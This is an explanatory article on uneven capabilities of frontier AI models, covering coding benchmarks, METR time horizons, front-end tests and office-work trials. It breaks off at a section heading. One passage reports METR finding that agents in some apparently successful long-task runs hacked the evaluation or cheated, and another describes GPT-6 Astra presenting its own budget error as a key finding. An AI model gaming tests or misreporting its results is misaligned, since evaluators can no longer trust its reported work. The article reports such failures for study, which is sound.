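# Uneven capability of frontier AI models: coding, user interfaces and office work

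## What does it mean for a model's capability to be uneven?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Its capability is uneven when it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Researchers also call this jaggedness. The question comes up most often about computer work: writing software, building the screens people use to operate it (the front-end), and producing office reports, spreadsheets and slide decks.

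Two trials from autumn 2026 illustrate the contrast. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. There seemed to be no public instructions for this. By his account, the model studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps, worked out how to light individual keys and take input from the knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first try. A few weeks earlier, the research group Epoch AI had asked the preceding version, Fable 5.1, to design a graphic in Epoch's own style and had supplied many examples. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the model produced a graph with too much information to communicate well, while an Epoch designer with the same assignment drew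 a clean, simple chart. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on Epoch's tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

### From the jagged frontier to "Jagged AGI"

The image of a jagged frontier comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which reports an experiment on management consultants, conducted with the Boston Consulting Group. The 758 participants each first did a task without AI to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the strongest model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

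About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market in 18 steps, from brainstorming and market segmentation to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. On a ten-point scale, human graders gave an average of 4.4 to the consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those who also had the introduction.

The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, and interviews with company insiders that contained details affecting how to read the figures. AI made the consultants less accurate on this task. Without it, 84.5% gave the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. Graders who did not know the correct answer still found the AI users' arguments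 more coherent and persuasive, even among wrong recommendations.

The experiment shows that such an edge existed, but gives little indication of how much consulting work lay beyond it. The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong if a consultant merely pasted in the materials, and they tested candidates before choosing one. They also measured people working with a model, so some of the damage came from consultants who trusted it too much. Still, two assignments of comparable complexity in the same profession fell on opposite sides of the edge, and experienced people could not tell which was which. The edge also moves. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and its staff have partly automated that step.

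For some years, the usual examples of uneven capability were mistakes that few adults make. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

Mollick's essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and therefore most whole jobs. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 falls just short of even this limited standard. The essay uses the term "Jagged AGI" for a system that is general and often expert but still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. According to Mollick, this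 unevenness has become harder to describe because it no longer consists mainly of basic mistakes or invented facts. The remaining weaknesses are largely in taste and judgment. For example, the first version of a literature-course website was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect this.

Epoch's tests found a similar failure. In a pilot experiment on other models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the amount of text they could process) so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then turned this small mistake into a serious one by treating the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

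Mollick's evidence comes from one experienced user's trials with early access. A misread clock is clearly the model's error, but Mollick admits that it can be hard to tell whether a disappointing result in these trials comes from a weakness in the AI, a vague request or a difference in taste.

### Uneven compared with whom?

People's abilities are uneven too, but the pattern is familiar, so no one finds it strange that a good tax lawyer may draw badly. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind preprint, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define jaggedness relative to this human pattern and call it "inherently anthropocentric". By their definition, a model is jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human ones, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth.

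They also propose a way to put a number on it. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the standard deviation σ of human scores:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks. Each z-score is capped, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't dominate J. J is zero if the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at every task.

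The worked example uses two tasks. On a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and σ was 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so z = 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, where people averaged 64.2% with a σ of 22.8 points, so z = −1.02. These z-scores give J = 1.50. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and J fell to 0.91. It improved on both tasks and became more even because its weaker skill improved more.

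Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks can hardly show more than that. The example does show that the results depend heavily on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from an expert group and the puzzle baseline from a more general one. The model's peak in mathematics would be higher if it were compared with ordinary adults. Any claim that a model is better at code than at slides has the same problem, because few office workers can program at all, while nearly all can make a passable slide.

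Models can also be compared with one another, which requires no human baseline. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch's combined benchmark scales but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. So frontier models do not all share the same profile of strengths and weaknesses.

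### Ability, reliability, quality and usefulness

Statements about what a model "can do" often run together four things that need separate evidence.

Best-case ability is what a model achieves at least once under good conditions. Mollick's keyboard is evidence only of best-case ability, because nobody reports how the same request would go on twenty other gadgets.

Reliability is how often a model succeeds when it repeats the same task. An office that makes the same chart every Monday cares far more about reliability than about the model's best result. Stanford HAI found that agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, still failed roughly one attempt in three on structured benchmarks in 2025.

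Work meets a professional's standard if the person responsible for it would pass it on unchanged. A model can be perfectly reliable and still miss this standard every time. In Epoch's October tests, the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

Economic usefulness is the value of a model's output minus the cost of the model and of the human time spent checking and repairing the work. Work that falls short of professional quality can still be useful. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business and doubted that it could run the business alone, but thought that a few hours of human work a week might make a real attempt possible. Usefulness can also be lower than a model's ability would suggest. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent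 Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks already do not justify the price of Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends the model for long and difficult jobs but judges it not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

### How tests grade a model

Most tests of computer work run the model as an agent, which means it works in a loop, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or files, until it submits a result. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory is called the harness. In Epoch's October tests, each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire. It got one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and better tools may raise it with no change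 in the model.

Suppose a sales manager gives an agent a folder of order records and asks for a web dashboard with monthly revenue by region, a filter for product lines, and one sentence on what changed last quarter. The folder also holds irrelevant files, as in some of the professional benchmarks described in Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*. The agent returns a page with a working filter and correct totals. But the region labels overlap on a laptop screen, and in its sentence the agent reports strong growth in the north when a single unusual order accounts for all of it.

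An automatic test is a program that checks the result. Here it might open the page, select each product line and compare the totals with figures computed separately. The dashboard passes this test. Such tests take little effort to run and give the same result every time, and someone could write another to detect overlapping labels. A test for a misleading sentence is much harder to write. Qualifiers therefore matter when evaluators report progress. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

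A rubric is a list of separate checks that a grader uses to mark the work. With ten checks, the dashboard might pass eight, including those for the totals and the filter, and fail the two for legible labels and a sound conclusion. It would score 80%, although the manager would send it back. If the rubric's writer hadn't thought of the unusual order, the same dashboard would score higher.

Pairwise ratings do away with the list. Raters see two dashboards side by side and choose one, and a formula converts many such choices into a score for each model, often called Elo after the chess system. In the usual chess formula, the chance that raters prefer A to B is

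1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Stanford HAI found that the best models from four companies were within 25 points of one another on the public Arena leaderboard in March 2026. A 25-point lead means that raters prefer the higher-scoring model about 54% of the time. The agent's dashboard could well lose to one with tidy labels and a wrong total if the raters don't check the sums. One dashboard also wins the comparison even when both are unfit for use.

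Grading takes human time, so many evaluators use a model judge, an AI model that applies the rubric or picks the winner. In the consultant study, an early example, GPT-4 agreed with human graders on whether the brand recommendation was correct in more than 97% of cases. On the open-ended shoe tasks, GPT-4 also ranked the groups with AI above the group without, but its scores were much higher. It gave the consultants without AI an average of 7.1, while human graders gave them 4.4. A model judge could therefore rank two dashboards correctly and still overrate both. If it received only the page's text, it would also miss the overlapping labels.

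Time horizon measures something else again: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced it at METR. They timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same ones. For each model, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, one then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In a simple form,

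chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h the model's time horizon and b the steepness of the fall. At t = h the chance is one half. If the dashboard would take an analyst three hours, and a model had a horizon of twelve hours with b equal to 1, the curve would give the model an 80% chance. The dashboard itself enters the calculation as a single point, a pass or a fail at three hours.

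The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of around 50 minutes. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the collection held few very long tasks, and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each multiplies the horizon by ten.

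A time horizon also depends on how strictly the work is graded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. The dashboard would count as a completed three-hour task under the automatic test, but not if the manager graded it.

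## How good are frontier models at software engineering?

Software engineering covers writing new programs, repairing and extending old ones, testing them, and working out why a running system has failed. Frontier models do best on the parts where a computer can easily check progress. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the job was to rebuild an existing program, find security flaws or make code run faster. They were significantly weaker at work that called for strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent. In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they have completed tasks that would take people weeks.

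### A repair task from start to finish

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, uses real repairs to open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. Its standard version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from 12 projects written in Python. Each project keeps its code in a repository. A user who finds a fault describes it in an issue. Someone then writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it to the project in a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the patch and either merges it into the main code or asks for changes. To make each task, the benchmark's designers took a merged pull request and restored the repository to its state before the repair.

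In an invented example, a user of a library for handling tables reports that sorting rows by date crashes whenever a row has no date. The user includes three lines of code that cause the crash and asks for rows without dates to go at the end.

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair. It does not receive the human solution or the tests.
2. It searches the code base for the sorting function, runs the user's three lines to reproduce the crash, and traces the crash to a comparison between a date and an empty value.
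3. It edits the function so that rows without a date go last, then runs the three lines again. Its changes to the files are the patch.
4. A separate program applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. Some of them failed before the human repair and passed after it. One of these might sort a small table with a missing date and check the order of the rows. Others, such as a test of sorting by name, passed all along, and show whether the patch has broken anything.
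5. If every test passes, the task counts as solved, and a single failure makes it unsolved. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

This procedure leaves out much of a programmer's job. Someone else has already noticed the bug, decided it was worth fixing and described it. The fixes are mostly small, and in a sample that METR (2026) studied, the human patches changed about 17 lines of code on average. No one reads the agent's patch, so the agent in the example could have copied the whole sorting function into a second file, or made it ten times slower, and still passed.

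Tests can also reject valid patches. If the user had not said where rows without a date belong, putting them first would be reasonable, but a test that expected them last would reject the patch. OpenAI attributes such flaws to how the tasks originate. Issues and pull requests come out of long exchanges between people, so the description, merged code and tests do not always match, and programmers write tests to confirm one particular change rather than to define every acceptable solution. People checked SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that would reject valid fixes, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

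Some tests do not run reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 of the 500 tasks, typically because a test needs a network connection or because software versions are incompatible. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A gap of a point or two between published scores may therefore mean very little. The original solutions are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

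### What the newer coding tests add

SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, keeps the format of the example but requires larger changes, usually across several files. Terminal-Bench instead gives the agent a command line and a job, such as compiling a program or setting up a server, and tests then check the state of the machine.

FrontierCode seems to put more weight on whether a project's maintainers would want the code. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on it with an added instruction to avoid unnecessary test files and complexity, follow the project's conventions, and aim for "clean, mergeable code". That instruction would hardly matter if the benchmark only checked whether the program worked.

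OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement from September 2026, gives scores on Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and another software engineering test, DeepSWE.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 63.6% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 53.5% |
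| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

A new model can look like a large advance in coding on one test and hardly any advance on another. GPT-6 Astra improved on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than 20 points on Terminal-Bench but by only 1.4 points on DeepSWE. Fable 5.1 gained 11 points over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench but scored slightly lower on the other three tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is within half a point of the top score on DeepSWE but trails the top score on Terminal-Bench by nearly 39 points.

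OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but its own table only partly supports this. Fable 5 is slightly ahead on both versions of FrontierCode, even though OpenAI mentions the extra instruction only for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 narrowly leads, 68.1 to 67.0, on a combined index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra was also behind Fable 5.1 on Epoch's combined scale for software engineering.

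Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are all newer than this table. METR found that Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step above Fable 5.1, which gives some idea of the progress since. But that finding rests on narrow evidence, mainly a version of the NanoGPT speedrun (a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible) and information that Anthropic supplied. Speeding up a training run takes different skills from repairing a large program that other people wrote.

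### METR's tests of longer and more open work

Even the newer coding tests mostly give the agent one defined job. METR uses time horizons to try to measure how well models handle longer jobs. Until November 2026, it calculated them from more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and normally ran each model six times on each task. METR designed the tasks to be self-contained, with instructions that someone new to the project could follow. It therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, rather than by someone who has known the code for years.

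In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

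On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's revised measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focusing on skills that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) repeats The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, the frontier reached the upper end of Cotra's January forecast before the end of the year.

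Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither task is ordinary programming, but designing a sound test is a large part of research engineering, so a model that can build experiments quickly still needs someone to decide which ones are worth building.

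Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In other publications, METR points to causes besides the shortage of long tasks with reliable human times. Open-ended work has no automatic test, so experts have to read the results. Successes also need checking, because METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR accepts a result, and evaluating a single model takes at least one to two weeks.

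Even an exact time horizon would hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed about half the time. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore little help in predicting whether such a model will complete a particular two-hour job, unless the user knows which group the job belongs to.

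Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what models achieve in practice. OpenAI and Google have published figures on tasks that their own staff give to models. Naam compares these with time horizons at 80% reliability, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolates these horizons from Epoch's combined capability scores instead of using METR's measurements, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Both could inflate the ratio. Still, a gap of this size fits METR's own warning that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work.

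### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A program may pass its tests even though nobody wants to maintain it. To see how often this happens, METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They decided whether to accept each one, gave a main reason if they refused, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

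People disagree about code, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than on the automatic tests. The maintainers were not objecting only to missing finishing touches. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

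METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards. The more serious reasons were that a patch solved the problem but broke other code, or that it did not properly solve the problem. The Decoder, reporting on the study, stressed that many refusals were for functional errors rather than style. In the sorting example, a patch might handle the user's three lines and the hidden test, yet crash when every date in the table is missing.

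The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many tasks where its predecessor had failed them, leaving poor code quality as the only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

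METR does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after comments, and METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, but METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study came out in autumn 2025, so the figure of one half should not be applied to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. It is also unclear from the study whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, automatic test scores rose almost 10 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but when METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

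Studies of pull requests in real projects have more mixed results. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compares agents' and people's changes meant to make programs faster. Projects merged 57% of the agents' changes and 65% of the people's, a much smaller gap than the METR maintainers' decisions would suggest. But half of the agents' merged changes went in within about two minutes, which leaves little time for careful review. The median for people's merged changes was 2.65 hours.

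The fact that a project merged a coding agent's performance fix is weak evidence that the fix works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged performance fixes by coding agents. Only 18 produced the required improvement on the main workload, while 9 produced no significant gain or made matters worse. In 17 of 28 fixes, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that anything had become faster. METR found a different weakness, in that maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests.

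Reviewers also treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) includes a survey of how willing reviewers are to accept a change without asking for more explanation once it has passed a project's automatic checks. For every type of change, the reviewers who were less willing when an AI had written it outnumbered those who were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 more willing. For refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), the figures were 146 and 21. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced reviewers distinguished less between AI-written and human-written changes.

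Open-source maintainers sometimes reject contributions for reasons that have little to do with the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) sorts the reasons maintainers gave for closing contributions they had marked as low-quality AI output. Some contributions had code that would not build or a fix that was wrong. Others were closed because the contributor had ignored the project's policy on AI, the maintainer opposed AI-written code on principle, or the change merely looked AI-written. Most of the time the maintainer left no comment or review. Acceptance rates from open-source projects therefore reflect maintainers' trust and limited time as well as the models' skill. METR avoided part of this problem by hiding who had written each patch.

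### Diagnosing a system that has failed

Engineers repairing a program usually have a description of what is wrong, but those who keep large online services running often have only symptoms. Customers see errors, dozens of alarms go off, and the cause may be in any of a hundred connected parts. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests this kind of diagnosis with 59 incidents in systems that run on Kubernetes, software for managing programs across many machines. The agent works from a snapshot with alerts, logs, measurements, records of requests and a map of how the services connect, without access to a live system. It has up to 100 turns to name the parts that caused the incident.

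In one public task, users of a website get errors. The alerts show when the trouble began. Logs and request records narrow the problem to traffic to the website's front-end, and the map of services shows which parts are affected. The configuration files then reveal a network rule that blocks all access to the front-end, and the correct answer names only that rule.

The scoring is strict. An agent that misses any of the true causes gets zero for the attempt. If it finds them all, its score is

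score = true causes named / all causes named

An agent that names only the network rule scores 1. If it also blames a healthy service that showed errors at the same time, it scores ½. If an incident has two causes and the agent finds only one, it scores 0.

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, every model scored below 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. These figures are averages over three attempts at each incident. Claude Opus 4.7 may have found all the causes of an incident more than 47% of the time but lost marks for also naming incorrect ones. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, so the scores may well be out of date.

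Artificial Analysis and IBM note that frontier models scored considerably higher on Terminal-Bench at the time. A program can grade both tests, so a difference in checkability cannot explain the gap. Part of the difficulty was knowing when to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns. Models that kept investigating tended to add side effects of the fault to their answers, or the mechanism the test's designers had used to cause it. Gemma 4 31B, another Google model, scored 37% at 14 cents per incident, compared with $2.23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

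## Do the interfaces that models build work?

A repair to a table library is complete when the library's functions return the right values, but a front-end also has to work for the person using it. In an online shop, the pages must render correctly, with legible text and nothing overlapping. Every control must work, so the search box must return results and the button under a lamp must add it to the basket. The shop must keep its state, the record of what the user has done so far, or the basket will be empty at the checkout. It must also work for people who are on phones, who navigate by keyboard because they cannot use a mouse, or who use a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud.

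Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that models have got much further with rendering than with the rest.

### Copies that look right but do little

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *UI2App*, gave six models only screenshots of web applications and asked for working copies. The benchmark has 600 screenshots of 95 open-source applications, between 3 and 14 for each. If a copy does not build, the model sees the error messages and gets up to three attempts to fix it. The request does not describe behaviour, so the model has to infer, for example, that the number on a basket icon should rise when someone adds an item.

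A program scores the appearance of each copy by matching its blocks of content with those of the original on size, text, position and colour. A separate interaction score covers seven kinds of behaviour, such as opening a menu, filtering a list or checking a form. Each kind that the screenshots imply has a weight. The weight is 1 if the behaviour affects only one part of a page, 2 if it changes data that other parts display, and 3 if its effect must survive a move to another page. The score for an application is

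score = 100 × sum of (weight achieved × result) / sum of weights required

where the result is 1 for working behaviour, ½ for partly working and 0 for failed, and the weight achieved cannot exceed the weight required. Suppose the screenshots of the shop imply a show/hide switch (weight 1), a product filter (2) and a lasting basket (3). A model builds a working switch, a filter that handles only some categories, and a half-working basket that affects only the page it is on. It earns 1 + 2 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2.5 of the 6 available, or about 42.

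Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's copies scored highest for appearance, at 73.2 out of 100, but got 8.1 for interaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.3 for appearance and had the highest interaction score, 36.8. In the two models' copies of one online shop, the testers pressed Add to Cart twice and then opened the basket page. Sonnet's copy updated the counter and carried the items across, while Gemini's copy looked better but did neither. As a group, the models had the most trouble with behaviour that has to last from page to page, on which Sonnet scored 15.8 and the other five models scored 3.5 or less.

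These scores don't distinguish between failing to guess what a control is for and failing to build it. GPT-6 Luna graded the applications from their code and screenshots, without clicking on anything. Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts on 45 of the applications with those of people who did click. GPT-6 Luna and the human graders agreed on about 82% of outcomes and ranked the six models in the same order.

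### Agents that try out the page

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave models written specifications for 219 tasks and tested what they built in a browser. Of these tasks, 149 are ordinary interfaces such as dashboards and games, and 70 are three-dimensional simulations such as a galaxy of particles. Each task has a set of tests, and there are about 3,000 tests in total. To run a test, an agent looks at the page, plans an action, carries it out by clicking, typing or dragging, and looks again. It then marks the requirement as fully met, partly met or not met. A partly met requirement counts as half, and if a page does not build, its requirements count as not met.

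Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the eight commercial models, with 46.1% on ordinary interfaces and 40.2% on simulations. About 30% of its ordinary interfaces failed to build. All of its simulations built, but about half of their outcomes were complete failures. Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell from 100% to 40% as Tsai and colleagues added requirements to the specification over nine steps. The grading is fairly dependable, since people agreed with the agent's grades on between 82 and 86 of 100 results, depending on which model had built the pages.

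All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Build failures, at least, seem to have become rarer. In UI2App, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built 95.8% of the applications on its first attempt and all of them after repairs, though the tasks and tools differed.

*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent instead of prepared tests to try out what models build. Its 1,000 requests, about half of them from real users, range from marketing pages to games. The agent looks at the finished page and then decides what to try, while software records the screen and sound. A model judge gives marks for functionality and appearance only after this session. When the judge gave marks as it went along, its agreement with human raters fell from 61.6% to 40.6%.

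Video can reveal faults in timing and movement that a still picture doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a Super Mario game whose code contained all the requested mechanics, and the judge provisionally gave it 8.0 for functionality. The recording then showed that Mario could not jump far enough to clear the first gap. The judge lowered the mark to 7.0, which is lenient for a game that can't be played past that point.

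Opus 4.7 had the highest overall scores of 13 models. It scored 83.3 when it worked as an agent on a project in React, a widely used toolkit for building interfaces, and 84.2 when it wrote a single file in one reply. But the judge's agreement with people was modest. Both preferred the same page or both called a tie in 61.6% of paired comparisons overall, and in 52.9% on functionality alone.

GPT-5.4 scored 6.9 for interaction in UI2App and about 78 overall in Cookie-Bench. In Cookie-Bench, the model had a written description of what the page should do, and the judge marked the page as a whole, so a page with a broken part could still score well. Neither score measures the share of pages ready for users.

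### Every main function at once

Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyFrontBench*, come closer to measuring that share. They interviewed more than 30 engineers and data analysts at the Chinese retailer JD.com and turned what they heard into 100 problems, with 764 tasks and 2,596 separate checks. Before any model starts work, reviewers identify the core tasks, which the user needs to reach the main goal, and the mandatory checks within them. A core task passes if all its mandatory checks pass and at least 80% of its checks pass overall. For an application with n core tasks, success is

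S = B × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

where B is 1 if the application builds and runs, and each P is 1 if that core task passes. Otherwise they are 0, so a single failed core task makes S zero.

Five models attempted 70 of the problems three times each, working as agents in a harness called OpenHands.

| Model | Average task score | Applications that succeeded | Problems solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
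| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.6% | 57.6% | 38.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.0% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.8% | 47.6% | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.6% | 40.0% | 14.3% |

On average the models scored 87.7% on tasks, but only 51.5% of their applications succeeded. Part of this gap arises because an application must pass all its core tasks to succeed. The models passed about 80% of individual core tasks. If an application has three core tasks and failures are independent, the chance of passing all three is 0.8³, or about 51%.

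An interface that scores well can still have serious failures. One financial dashboard had an average task score of 90.5%, but when the tester entered a negative transfer amount, the page made it positive without warning and went on to the confirmation screen. A valid transfer did not change the budget view. Unresponsive controls were seldom the problem, since the models averaged 95.3% on tasks about direct responses to clicks, drags and typing. Every model was weakest on appearance.

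On average, a model succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 48.6% of the problems. A developer with a broken application may therefore get a working one by asking again, but has to notice the fault first. Switching the harness to OpenCode also raised GLM-5.3's success rate by 9 percentage points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 12.

The figure of about one half depends on the threshold that Qiao and colleagues chose for success. On the 30 problems they used to choose the 80% threshold, 50.9% of applications succeeded. The success rate would have been 58.2% with a threshold of 75% and 44.9% with a threshold of 90%. GPT-5.5, which judged the applications, matched human verdicts on 83.5% of individual checks. One wrong verdict on a mandatory check can reverse an application's overall result, and the researchers have not yet compared these overall results with human decisions. All the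 problems came from one company and were written in Chinese, and the study did not test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model.

### Correcting a page over several rounds

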